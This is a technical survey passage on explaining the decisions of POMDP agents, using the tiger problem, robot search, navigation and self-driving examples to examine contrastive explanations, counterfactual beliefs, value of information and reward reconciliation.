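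Planners use fixed plans when a robot can't gain information as it acts. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2026), a set of lecture slides, introduces conformant plans for this case. The slides also list two approximations that remove uncertainty by assuming the most likely state or the most likely observation. In the tiger problem, both produce a single path that would make a poor explanation. If the tiger is certainly on the left, opening the right-hand door now is worth 10 and listening first is worth only 8.5. If the next sound will certainly come from the left, listening is worth 5.34, which ranks the actions correctly but overstates the value of listening. The user would also reasonably ask why the agent needs to listen if it already knows what it will hear.

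An explanation of an information-gathering action needs at least two branches that lead to different later actions. For an action that only changes the world, one path may be enough if the agent would continue in the same way whatever it observed.

### Shortening the tree

Policy trees grow quickly. If ten observations are possible at each step, a tree that covers ten decisions has more than a billion nodes. The program can shorten the tree without losing anything by merging paths that reach the same belief with the same number of decisions left, since they continue in the same way. In the tiger problem, left-then-right and right-then-left are two such paths. The program can also cut a branch short and report the value of the belief at that point, but the user then has to take that value on trust.

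Observations that lead to the same later behaviour can share a branch. Azeem and colleagues group related observations when they combine finite-state controllers with decision trees, which removes redundancy and highlights the variables that determine what the agent does. They present this as a first technical step towards explanations. The grouping can also be used to check whether an information-gathering action was useful. If every observation ends up in one group, the agent would behave the same way whatever it learned, so the information had no use.

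Dropping unlikely branches is riskier. In the tiger tree, the agent has a probability of only 0.0225 of hearing the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door and finding the tiger there. An explanation that omitted every branch with a probability below 0.05 would make the plan look entirely safe and put the value of listening at 5.62 instead of 3.48.

A better rule accounts for how much reward is at stake. If a program drops a branch that has probability $p$ and starts $k$ steps ahead, the action value can be wrong by at most $\gamma^k p$ times the range of values the branch could have. The program can keep dropping branches as long as the total possible error is smaller than the gap between the two actions, here 9.98. The branch in which the next sound comes from the right could shift the value by up to 0.95 × 0.255 × 110 = 26.6, so it has to stay. The branch in which the agent meets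 the tiger could shift it by only 2.4, so the rule would allow dropping it. The comparison between listening and opening the door would still come out right, but the user wouldn't learn that the plan can end with the tiger. I would keep the worst outcome in the explanation however little it contributes.

An explanation can also leave out what the user already understands. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a method that learns a model of the world, uses it to find the steps that matter for reaching the goal, and estimates which of them the user has not understood. The method assumes that the user and the robot share the same states and differ only in what they know about the transitions between them. With a POMDP agent, they may also differ in their beliefs. A user who is certain the tiger is on the left will find the second branch of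 the tree irrelevant until the program also explains the 0.85.

### Comparing expected consequences

Explanations of this kind existed before they were used for POMDP agents. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for agents that can see the state. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

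The method builds a second policy from the user's question by adding a bonus to the value of the actions the user suggested. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to what the agent learned. The method then simulates both policies, translates the results into terms such as "next to the monster", and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

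In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's policy over those that covered a single action, and they tended to prefer explanations with ample information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was mostly obvious in this simple grid. Their method usually follows only the most probable path under each policy, although they mention that a program could build the full set of possible paths. The full set would be necessary for a problem where a tiger's location is hidden.

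In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024), the user sees the path that the agent took and draws another one. The program treats the drawing as a fixed sequence of actions and compares it with the agent's policy by averaging what each would achieve over all possible futures from the initial belief.

To explain where the reward comes from, the method splits it into features. A feature function $\phi(s,a)$ marks which of a list of things happen when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a weight for each feature turns these marks into a reward: $R(s,a) = \alpha \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The feature expectation $\mu^\pi(b)$ is the discounted number of times each feature is expected to occur under policy $\pi$. A program can calculate it with the same recursion as the value:

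$$\mu^{\pi}(b) = \phi(b,\pi(b)) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,\pi(b))\,\mu^{\pi}(b_{\pi(b),o})$$

Here $\phi(b,a)$ is the average of $\phi(s,a)$ under the belief, and the value of the policy is $V^\pi(b) = \alpha \cdot \mu^\pi(b)$. This separates how often each feature occurs, $\mu^\pi(b)$, from how much it matters, $\alpha$.

In the tiger problem, the natural features are listening, opening the safe door and opening the tiger's door, with weights of −1, 10 and −100. At a belief of 0.85 with two decisions left, multiplying each expectation by its weight gives:

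| Course of action | Listening | Safe door | Tiger's door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door now | 0.00 | 8.50 | −15.00 | −6.50 |
| Listen, then open it whatever the sound | −1.00 | 8.08 | −14.25 | −7.18 |
| Listen, then choose by the sound | −1.24 | 6.86 | −2.14 | 3.48 |

(The second row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) Compared with opening the door now, listening and then choosing by the sound loses 2.88 through listening penalties and missed rewards, but gains 12.86 by avoiding the tiger. This is a much better explanation than a difference of 9.98 between two action values, because a user who thinks the model's penalty for meeting the tiger is too large can see exactly which figure they disagree with.

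### Two search-and-rescue cases

Kraske and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated robot that searches a square grid for a missing person. The person doesn't move and is equally likely to be in any cell at the start. The robot receives a noisy observation of the person's position when it is within one cell of them, and a perfect one when it is in the same cell. Moves always succeed and use one unit of battery. The search ends when the robot finds the person or has just enough battery left to return to its starting point. Finding the person earns a large reward, and visiting certain cells of interest earns small ones. The researchers compute the robot's policy in advance with SARSOP, an approximate solver, and treat it as optimal.

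In the first case, finding the target is worth 500, a single cell of interest is worth 3, and the battery has 25 units. The robot follows its policy and finds the target in a far corner. The user, who now knows where the target was, asks why the robot didn't collect the small reward on the way and then go straight there. On this run, the user's path would have earned a discounted reward of 334, compared with 270 for the robot's.

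In the second case, the target is worth 100, three cells of interest are worth 3, 1 and 1, and the battery has only 12 units. The user asks why the robot didn't visit the cell worth 3. The battery can't cover that trip, so the program compares the policy with a shortened version of the user's path. Kraske and colleagues report these feature expectations for the two cases:

| Case and course of action | Cell worth 3 | Cells worth 1 | Target | Battery limit |
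|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, robot's policy | 0.036 | none | 0.731 | 0.0 |
| Case 1, user's path | 0.684 | none | 0.296 | 0.0 |
| Case 2, robot's policy | 0.0 | 0.202 and 0.354 | 0.550 | 0.346 |
| Case 2, user's path | 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.684 | 0.241 | 0.559 |

Multiplying the first case's expectations by the weights gives an expected reward of about 366 for the robot's policy and about 150 for the user's path. Nearly all the difference comes from the target. The user's path looked better only because the user already knew where the target was, so judging the robot by that run makes the same mistake as explaining a past action with a smoothed belief. Kraske and colleagues similarly suggest explaining that, over all possible target locations, the robot's policy finds the target about twice as often, and that the target matters far more than the cell of interest.

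The phrase "twice as often" is based on discounted feature expectations, not plain probabilities. The published figures fit a 5 × 5 grid, a start in one corner and a discount factor of 0.95. Under those assumptions, the user's path covers nine of the 25 cells and so finds the target with probability 0.36, which discounting reduces to the 0.296 in the table. On that path, the robot reaches the cell of interest in 84% of cases, not 68%. Kraske and colleagues suggest that these numbers are below 1 because the search can end early in any cell, but that explains only part of the reduction. "Twice as often" is still correct here, because discounting can only lower a figure, so the policy must find the target at least 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the user's path. In general, though, a program that tells users how often something happens should calculate the plain probabilities separately.

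The second case shows a limit of the feature expectations themselves. The suggested explanation is that the battery makes the cell worth 3 impossible to reach, and that the policy finds the target more often. The zeros in the table show only that neither course of action reaches the cell. They would also be zero if the robot could reach the cell but expected more reward elsewhere. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation also draws on knowledge of the battery. The battery feature has a weight of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the reward, even though the battery limit cuts the search short.

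The comparison also favors the robot because its policy reacts to what the sensor detects, while the user's path continues even when a target is in the next cell. Kraske and colleagues consider it a substantial assumption that the user would never react to new information, and they expect explanations to improve if the method accounts for how observations affect the user's reasoning. The user can't tell how much of the gap comes from choosing a worse route and how much from ignoring the sensor.

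A fairer comparison would add a third course of action that starts along the user's route but can react to observations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes similar methods for other planning problems, which turn the user's suggestion into a constraint and have the planner produce a new plan that satisfies it. If the suggestion is only a first action, a POMDP planner has already solved the constrained problem, because $Q(b,a)$ assumes that the agent continues with its policy after action $a$. Kraske and colleagues' calculation would also work for a policy that starts along the user's route and then reacts to observations, since it needs only a policy whose feature expectations the program can compute.

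The user also has to notice something odd and draw an alternative, which is easy on a map but harder in most other problems. Kraske and colleagues would therefore like the program to predict when users will be confused and offer an explanation without being asked. They leave translating the numbers into plain language to future work, and they didn't test the explanations on users.

### Which causes to mention

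Translating the numbers also means choosing which to mention. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of cause that an explanation can cite: features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities, and future states with their values. Its method represents the planner's calculation as a causal graph and searches the graph for sets of variables that caused the choice. Roughly, a set qualifies if changing it, possibly along with some other variables, could have led to a different action, and if its actual values were enough to produce the action the agent took.

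In a user study, 189 people saw a simulated car and ranked explanations of its actions, all written with the same template. Causal explanations based on state features and on future states tied for first place, ahead of those based on rewards or transitions. The three older methods in the comparison each ranked below the causal explanations of the same kind. The car could see its state, unlike an agent planning under partial observability. Participants only ranked the explanations, so the study doesn't show that they understood the car any better. A later journal article, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), reports a strong preference for its explanations across two user studies.

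For a POMDP agent, the present situation is a belief, so the two favourites correspond to the belief history and the policy tree.

### One explanation from both records

Programmers who debug agents already move between the two kinds of question. In Ahlbrecht's approach, a programmer asks why the agent executed an action, then asks about the answer, and works back through the execution trace to the origin of the bug. Winikoff's *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* defines "why?" and "why not?" questions and their answers for AgentSpeak, a language for writing agents with explicit beliefs and goals.

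*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) explains the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, also from a single trace. Its explanations consist of three kinds of time-tagged factors: the goals an action served, the conditions the agent believed to be true, and its preferences between options. The method leaves out a precondition if an earlier action in the trace was guaranteed to make it true. These agents treat a belief as a condition that holds or doesn't, so the explanations don't include the probabilities that a POMDP agent acts on.

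*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies four works that explain actions by both the important features of the situation and the expected outcomes. In one, from 2016, Wang and colleagues fill sentence templates with information taken directly from a POMDP. Their agent can justify an action by its expected reward, describe how likely different outcomes are, or report its observation. Kraske and colleagues point out that the user of this system can't propose an alternative.

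For the tiger problem, a program can answer both questions from one table if it saves the belief and the action values at every decision. Suppose the agent has five decisions in total. It listens three times, hears the tiger on the left twice and then on the right, and decides to listen again:

| Decisions left | Belief in "tiger left" | Value of listening | Value of opening right | Next sound | Change in log-odds |
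|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 3.27 | −45.00 | Left | +1.735 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 4.49 | −6.50 | Left | +1.735 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 6.97 | 6.68 | Right | −1.735 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 3.48 | −6.50 | Not yet heard | |

The user asks why the agent is listening yet again when most of the sounds have come from the left. A complete explanation could read:

The agent started with no idea where the tiger was. It has heard the tiger on the left twice and on the right once. Each sound is right 85% of the time, so the sound from the right cancelled one of the others, and the agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. If it opened the right-hand door now, it would have a 15% chance of meeting the tiger. If it listens first, there is a 74.5% chance that it will hear the tiger on the left again. It would then be 97% sure and would open the right-hand door. Otherwise it would be back to 50% and would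 leave both doors closed. Listening first cuts the chance of meeting the tiger from 15% to about 2%. It also lowers the chance of getting the reward from 85% to 72%, but the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times as large as the reward.

The first paragraph comes from the belief history and the other two from the policy tree.

The user may then ask why the agent didn't open the door when it was 97% sure. The tree saved at that decision shows that listening had a slightly higher value than opening the door, 6.97 against 6.68. The value of listening already included the 17% chance that the next sound would come from the right and leave the agent where it is now, which is what happened.

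## What belief or information would have changed the decision?

The action values 6.97 and 6.68 explain why the agent in the tiger problem listened again when it was 97% sure and had three decisions left, but they don't show how much would have had to change for it to open the door. A program can find out by computing a counterfactual. It changes something the decision depended on, recomputes the action values, and reports the point at which the agent would have acted differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two questions of this kind from earlier work on learned agents: what if the features of the state had been different, and what if the agent had pursued a different goal? For an agent that can't see the state, the question about features has two versions, because the program can either change the belief directly or give the agent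 a piece of information and update the belief from it.

### How sure would the agent have to be?

In the tiger problem, the belief is a single number $b$, the probability that the tiger is on the left, so the decision changes when $b$ crosses a threshold. With one decision left, the threshold is 0.90, as given in the first section.

With two decisions left, the agent can still act on what it hears. Close to the threshold, it would open the right-hand door after another sound from the left and listen again after a sound from the right. This makes the value of listening

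$$Q(b,\text{listen}) = -1 + 0.95\,[\,10 \times 0.85b - 100 \times 0.15(1-b) - (0.85 - 0.7b)\,] = 22.99b - 16.06$$

The terms in brackets are the reward from the safe door, the penalty from the tiger's door and the penalty for listening once more, each weighted by its probability. Opening the right-hand door is worth $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$, and the two values are equal at a threshold of $b = 0.965$. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.974 with three decisions left and 0.976 with no limit on the number of decisions.

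The agent would have opened the door if it had been 97.4% sure instead of 97.0%. A user can see that the agent was close to the threshold without knowing the scale of the rewards. But the threshold depends on the whole model. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, where the game continues after a door opens, an agent with two decisions left never opens a door, however sure it is. Opening one would move the tiger at random, and the agent would have to make its last decision with no idea where the tiger is.

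No sequence of sounds produces a belief of 0.974, so a user can't find this threshold by watching the agent. A user may therefore find it easier to think about a different history. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) takes this approach in a logic of knowledge. Its method searches for the sequence of actions closest to the real one after which the agent would know that some fact is false. For example, if the agent has picked up and dropped an object and knows that it is broken, adding a repair to the sequence is enough for the agent to know that it is not broken. A POMDP agent can't choose what it hears, so here the program has to change the observations rather than the actions.

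In the last decision of the previous section, the agent had heard left, left, right. With two decisions remaining and a belief of 0.85, it listened. If the third sound had come from the left, the agent's belief would have been 0.995 and it would have opened the door. It would also have opened the door without the third sound, because its belief would have been 0.970, above the threshold of 0.965. Removing either sound from the left instead lowers the belief to 0.5, and the agent still listens. Of the three sounds, only the one from the right changes the decision when removed, although removing it changes the belief least, by 0.12 compared with 0.35 for either of the others. Ranking observations by their effect on the belief can therefore put the one that mattered for the action last.

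With more than two states, the belief can change in many directions. If the policy consists of alpha-vectors, solving one linear program for each of the foil's vectors finds the nearest belief at which the agent would choose the foil. That belief might assign probability to a state that the agent's observations have already ruled out, so the search should exclude such states.

### A classroom or a hallway

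A robot's belief about an unfamiliar building includes too many possible floor plans for anyone to read. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) uses a planner that reduces the belief to a few numbers. The robot sees perfectly within the range of its sensors and knows where its goal is, but not which way leads there. The planner treats each boundary between seen and unseen space as a subgoal. If the robot explores beyond a boundary, it either finds a route to the goal or reaches a dead end and turns back.

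For each subgoal, a neural network looks at a panoramic image and estimates three properties: the probability $P_S$ that the subgoal leads to the goal, the further cost $R_S$ if it does, and the cost $R_E$ of exploring it if it doesn't. The planner then calculates an expected cost:

$$Q(b,a) = D(b,a) + P_S R_S + (1-P_S)\left[R_E + \min_{a'} Q(b',a')\right]$$

$D(b,a)$ is the distance to the subgoal through known space, and $b'$ is the belief after the robot has found a dead end there. Since $Q$ is a cost in this planner, the robot chooses the subgoal with the lowest $Q$.

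Suppose the robot is at a junction where it can enter a classroom or follow a hallway. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the goal is 40 metres from the junction through the classroom or 50 through the hallway. Going into a dead end and back adds 30 metres in the classroom and 80 in the hallway. If one way is a dead end, the other leads to the goal. The robot assigns a 90% probability to the classroom leading to the goal and 75% to the hallway. The expected distance is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (30 + 50) = 44 metres if it tries the classroom first and 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × (80 + 40) = 67.5 metres if it tries the hallway first, so it enters the classroom.

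A user might ask why the robot didn't follow the hallway. It would have done so if it had assigned the classroom a probability of 31%, or if it had assigned the classroom 66% and the hallway 95%. Both answers are correct, and there are infinitely many others, so the program needs a rule for choosing one.

Stein's program uses gradient descent to change the neural network's weights slightly in the direction that most quickly reduces the cost of the user's choice relative to the robot's. It then re-estimates the properties, and repeats both steps until the robot would prefer the user's choice. The explanation gives the properties before and after. Because the program changes the properties only by changing the weights, the new properties are ones the network can produce. Gradient descent is meant to keep the change small but doesn't guarantee the smallest one.

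To keep the explanation short, the program ranks the properties by how much they contribute to the change and uses only the top four. In one simulated maze, a green path on the floor marked the only route to the goal, but a poorly trained robot went elsewhere. According to the explanation, the robot would have followed the path if it had believed that its own choice had a 36% chance of leading to the goal instead of 98%, and that the green path had a 94% chance instead of 86%. Two costs also changed by a fraction of a metre. An engineer can see from this that the 98% estimate was the mistake.

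The other properties also change, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Stein argues that the explanation is still accurate, since updating the network until the four properties reach their new values would change the robot's behaviour. But a user will probably think that those four changes alone are enough to change the decision, and the method doesn't ensure that they are. The program could check this by putting only the four new values into the cost equation, then add more properties if the decision stays the same.

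### Training the robot on its explanations

Stein also uses the explanation procedure to train the network. During training, an oracle that knows the whole map identifies the best subgoal at each step. The program takes one step towards an explanation of why the robot didn't choose that subgoal, keeps the new weights, and moves on to the next example. Stein argues that a robot trained this way would navigate badly if the explanations carried no useful information.

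Stein tested each planner on 1,000 trips in mazes and 1,000 in simulated university buildings based on real floor plans. The planner without learning treats all unseen space as empty:

| Planner | Average distance, mazes | Average distance, buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learning without explanation steps | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Explanation steps, all properties | 14.94 | 43.52 |
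| Explanation steps, four properties | 14.94 | 42.46 |

The large improvement in the mazes overstates the benefit of the explanation steps, because ordinary training, with labels for which subgoals lead to the goal, would have been enough there. Stein reduced the weight of that training by a factor of 40 for all the learned planners to make the effect of the explanation steps visible. The buildings are a fairer test, and in them the best planner shortened trips by 9.1% compared with no learning, while the planner without explanation steps shortened them by 5.1%.

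In a further experiment, Stein used single explanations to correct the robot during the 50 building trips on which the learned planner did worst compared with the planner without learning. At the start of the longest stretch of bad decisions in each trip, the program generated an explanation and kept the changed network for the rest of the trip. This reduced the average distance from 124.24 to 93.77 with four properties and to 92.81 with all of them, but the planner without learning still did better, at 85.05. In some cases the program produced no usable correction because the gradients became too small or the new values were impossible, such as a negative cost.

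These experiments show that the explanations contain information that can improve a neural network, but not that a person could use the explanations, because the oracle made all the corrections. Stein also warns that a network trained for short trips may learn to exaggerate some probabilities so that the robot doesn't miss a possible route. A reported 98% would then match the calculation used to choose the action but would not be a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

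### Giving the agent the missing information

A program can also give the agent true information, rather than a new belief, and see what it does. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Sequential Information Probing, which uses two models. The original is the agent's own POMDP, and the mirror is a copy in which the agent also observes a chosen set of features $F$ perfectly. The program evaluates the agent in the original and again when it starts in the mirror and later returns to the original, and the difference between the two results measures the effect of the information.

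In their main example, a self-driving car at an intersection can take an efficient route or a slower one that begins with a right turn. Its estimates of the traffic in two lanes improve while it waits and get worse when it moves. The car waits and then turns right, because it would be risky to stop halfway across and look again. If the program reveals both lanes for one step, the car waits less but still turns right. If it reveals them for several steps, the car sometimes takes the efficient route. The effect of the information therefore depends on how long it lasts, and Mahmud and colleagues consider three ways of ending it:

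- Exactly $K$ steps. The agent knows how long the information will last and plans accordingly.
- A geometric number of steps. After each step the agent stays in the mirror with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise returns. It plans for the information but can't count on having it at the next step.
- Myopic use. The agent stays for $K$ steps but keeps its original policy. It acts on the sharper belief without planning for any further information.

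The Value of Information is the expected reward that the agent loses by not having the information:

$$\text{VoI}(b,F,K) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[V_{F,s}(b,K) - V(b)\right]$$

The average runs over the agent's belief because the program doesn't know the true state $s$ either. For exactly $K$ steps, the value with information is

$$V_{F,s}(b,K) = R(b_{F,s},a) + \gamma\sum_{b'}P(b'\mid b_{F,s},a)\,V_{F,s'}(b',K-1), \qquad a=\pi_F(b_{F,s})$$

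Here $b_{F,s}$ is the belief after the agent learns the features $F$ of state $s$ and rules out every state that doesn't match them. $\pi_F$ is the best policy for an agent with this information, and $s'$ is the next true state. When $K$ reaches zero, the value becomes the ordinary $V$. The geometric version replaces the last term with $\lambda$ times the value of staying in the mirror plus $1-\lambda$ times the value of returning. The myopic version replaces $\pi_F$ with the original policy.

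In the tiger problem, if an agent with a belief of 0.85 and two decisions left learns the tiger's location, it opens the safe door and gets 10. Without the information, its best action is worth 3.48, so the information is worth 10 − 3.48 = 6.52.

If there are several features, the program computes the value of every subset and uses Shapley values to divide the total among the features, as in the earlier example with three sounds. Suppose an agent earns 10 for correctly saying whether two hidden coins match. Its expected reward is 5 if it sees neither coin or only one, and 10 if it sees both. Each coin gets credit for 2.5, which is a fair division, but buying a sensor for only one coin would waste money because seeing one coin alone doesn't raise the expected reward.

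### Bounds on the value of information

Mahmud and colleagues show that the value is zero if the program reveals no features or reveals them for no steps, and that the Shapley shares add up to the total. Myopic use can't be worth more than exactly $K$ steps of information used optimally, since the agent that plans for the information could always choose to act like the myopic one. They also state lower and upper bounds:

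$$0 \le \text{VoI}(b,F,K) \le Q_{MDP}(b) - V^*(b)$$

The lower bound holds because an agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) presents this argument as a proof. The argument requires an optimal policy, so an agent with a badly approximated policy may do worse with more information.

The upper bound depends on what $Q_{MDP}(b)$ means. In the usual definition, the agent chooses one action under its present belief and sees the true state from then on. For the tiger at 0.85, the best such action is to listen, which gives a reward of −1 and then a certain reward of 10 one step later, for a discounted value of 8.5. The upper bound is then 8.5 − 3.48 = 5.02, which is less than the information's actual value of 6.52. The bound also fails when the number of decisions is unlimited, where the information's value is 4.98 and the bound is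 3.48.

The bound does hold if the agent sees the state before its first action, which gives an average value of 10. Mahmud and colleagues want to use the bound to scale the value of information from 0 to 1, but with the usual definition, the tiger's location would score 1.3.

### Lacking information and seeking it

Mahmud and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to seek information that has a high value. The tiger problem gives a counterexample if the agent is deaf, so that each sound is right only half the time. With two decisions left and a belief of 0.85, its best plan is to listen twice, which is worth −1.95. Perfect information is now worth 11.95, nearly twice as much as in the original problem, but the agent can't seek it. The value of perfect information measures how much the agent loses by not knowing where the tiger is, and that loss is larger when its sensors are poor.

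Other definitions of the value of information separate what the sensors provide from what is still missing. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) compares an agent that has its usual observations with one that has none, and proves that the difference in value is never negative and never larger than the value of perfect information. In the tiger problem, the sounds are worth nothing to the deaf agent and 3.48 − (−1.95) = 5.43 to the agent with normal hearing. Perfect information would add 6.52 for the hearing agent, for a total of 11.95.

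*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) also uses the term "value of information", but for how much better an information-gathering action is than the best other action. Here, listening is better than opening the right-hand door by 9.98. An explanation that reports a "value of information" should define it, since the same belief can give 5.43, 6.52 or 9.98 depending on the definition.

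To explain a particular piece of behaviour, Mahmud and colleagues add a second measure, the Influence of Information. It compares how likely the agent would be to take the observed actions with and without the information. For a behaviour $\tau$ with actions $a_0,\dots,a_T$, it is

$$\text{IoI}(\tau,F) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0,\dots,s_T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid b_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi_F(a_t\mid b_{t,F,s_t})\right]$$

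The average is over the states the agent might have passed through, and $b_{t,F,s_t}$ is the belief at step $t$ once the agent knows the features $F$ of state $s_t$. Logarithms to base 2 give the value in bits. A positive value means the informed agent would be less likely to behave this way. According to Mahmud and colleagues, this distinguishes information-seeking from goal-oriented behaviour, because an agent that already has the information doesn't need to look for it.

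A deterministic policy gives every action except the one it chooses a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the program has to make the policy slightly random. Mahmud and colleagues offer a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{Q(b,a)}$, and an $\epsilon$ rule, which gives the best action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides the rest equally among the others.

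Under the softmax rule, influence for a single decision is roughly the information's value minus the amount by which the information raises $Q$ for the action the agent took. When the agent listens at 0.85, these amounts are 6.52 and 5.02, which gives an estimate of 1.50 in natural-logarithm units, while the actual influence is 1.70. Mahmud and colleagues bound the error by $\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This bound is correct for one decision, but errors can add up over several, so the bound should grow with the number of decisions.

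### Does the measure separate the two kinds of behaviour?

The tiger problem is small enough to test the claim. Listening at 0.85 gathers information, and opening the right-hand door at 0.970 goes for the reward. With two decisions left, both are the agent's best actions. Their influence in bits is:

| Action | Softmax rule | $\epsilon$ rule, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Listening at 0.85 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
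| Opening the right-hand door at 0.970 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The measure separates the two actions well under the $\epsilon$ rule but ranks them in the wrong order under the softmax rule. The agent has a 3% chance of being wrong about the door, and in that case the softmax rule makes an informed agent so unlikely to open that door that this one case dominates the average. The result also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the softmax figure for listening from 2.5 to 21.6 bits without changing any of the agent's decisions.

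The deaf agent is a harder test. It "listens" only to put off opening a door, and an informed agent would open the safe one immediately. Under the $\epsilon$ rule, its listening scores 7.6 bits, the same as for an agent with normal hearing, although it learns nothing. The car at the intersection has a similar problem. It turns right out of caution, not to gather information, but Mahmud and colleagues report that the turn becomes less likely when the program reveals both lanes for several steps.

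A high influence therefore means that the agent acted as it did because it was uncertain. It may have been trying to reduce the uncertainty or only to stay safe despite it. A program can find out which by withholding the observation that follows the action. Without the sounds, the agent with normal hearing loses 5.43 and the deaf agent loses nothing. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) builds a similar comparison into the planner, which branches on observations only where they matter enough to the decision.

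Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, withheld observations from trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks. Most policies did about as well when they sensed only every fifth step, and on three manipulation tasks the first observation was almost enough. Fully trained policies also depended less on their sensors than policies from early in training. In these simulations, the sensors were perfect and actions had predictable results, so a good policy could predict the missing observations. When they added random movements to a simple grid world, withholding observations did more harm.

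### Tests on driving problems

Mahmud and colleagues tested their method on four POMDPs for a self-driving car: an unprotected left turn, the intersection described above, an intersection with a traffic light, and a pedestrian near an intersection. The models have 12 to 36 states. The researchers solved each one 30 times and found the explanations very consistent across runs. A version that uses deep reinforcement learning for larger problems was less consistent. It also correctly predicted the original policy's actions only 91% to 99% of the time, so some of its explanations describe an agent that would have acted differently.

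The three ways of ending the information don't always agree about which features matter. The table gives the rank correlation between their orderings by value of information, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Comparison | Left turn | Intersection | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $K$ steps and geometric | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Exactly $K$ steps and myopic | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
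| Geometric and myopic | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

In the pedestrian problem, a developer who switches from the version with exactly $K$ steps to the faster myopic version gets an almost unrelated ranking. The version with exactly $K$ steps takes the longest to compute, and the time rises steeply with $K$, but it is the only one in which the car crosses the intersection because its plan accounts for still seeing the traffic on the next step.

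Mahmud and colleagues also asked whether the value of information at the start of a behaviour predicts which features will influence it. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.89, depending on the problem and the version. This is evidence that the two measures are related, but it doesn't show that either one detects information-seeking, because nobody labelled which behaviours were attempts to gather information.

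The researchers then installed the method in a real self-driving car with a safety driver. The developers' screen showed a question mark on each feature, drawn more strongly when the value of information was higher. In one case, a traffic light turned green but the car did not move. A question mark appeared on the light because it had just changed and the car's belief about it was still uncertain. The system produced ten explanations per second for each of about 20 POMDPs, fast enough for developers to use while the car was driving.

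*Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing*, a patent document, describes using the measured differences to update the car's decision process. This step needs care because strong uncertainty about the traffic light, for example, could mean that the camera is poor, the belief update reacts too slowly, or the light is hard to see, and each would need a different repair.

### Changing what the agent wants

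A user may disagree with an action because they want something different. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, try to infer the difference from one disagreement. The agent chooses an action, the user proposes another, and the program looks for the smallest change to the reward weights that would make the user's action at least as good:

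$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert w - w_0\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_w(b,a_{\text{user}}) \ge Q_w(b,a_{\text{agent}})$$

Here $w$ holds the feature weights, $w_0$ holds the agent's own weights, and the program minimises the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The method estimates action values with the planner DESPOT. To search for weights, it tries many random sets, keeps the best ones and samples new sets near them.

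The example is a company with two repair workers and three customers whose heating or cooling may break down. The penalty for leaving a fault too long is 250 at the first location and 125 at each of the others. When all three have faults, the program sends both workers to the first location, but the user would send one of them to the second. The estimated weights are 0.680 for the first location and between 0.999 and 1.007 for everything else. The suggested explanation to the user is that they seem to give the penalty at the first location about 70% of the weight it has in the program. The user may have forgotten that this penalty was higher.

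The tiger problem shows how much the method assumes. At a belief of 0.85 with two decisions left, the agent listens, but a user says they would open the right-hand door. With the feature expectations from the previous section, opening the door is at least as good as listening if $1.24\,w_{\text{listen}} + 1.64\,w_{\text{safe}} \ge 12.86\,w_{\text{tiger}}$. The smallest change that satisfies this condition lowers only the weight for the tiger, from 1 to 0.22. The program would report that the user seems to put the penalty for meeting the tiger at 22, not 100.

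But the user may agree about the penalty and be more than 96.5% sure that the tiger is on the left. The method assumes that the user shares the agent's belief, model of the world, planning horizon and reward features, and chooses the best action given their own weights. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. At a belief of 0.970 with three decisions left, for instance, a user who would open the door may have the same belief and rewards as the agent but think only two decisions ahead.

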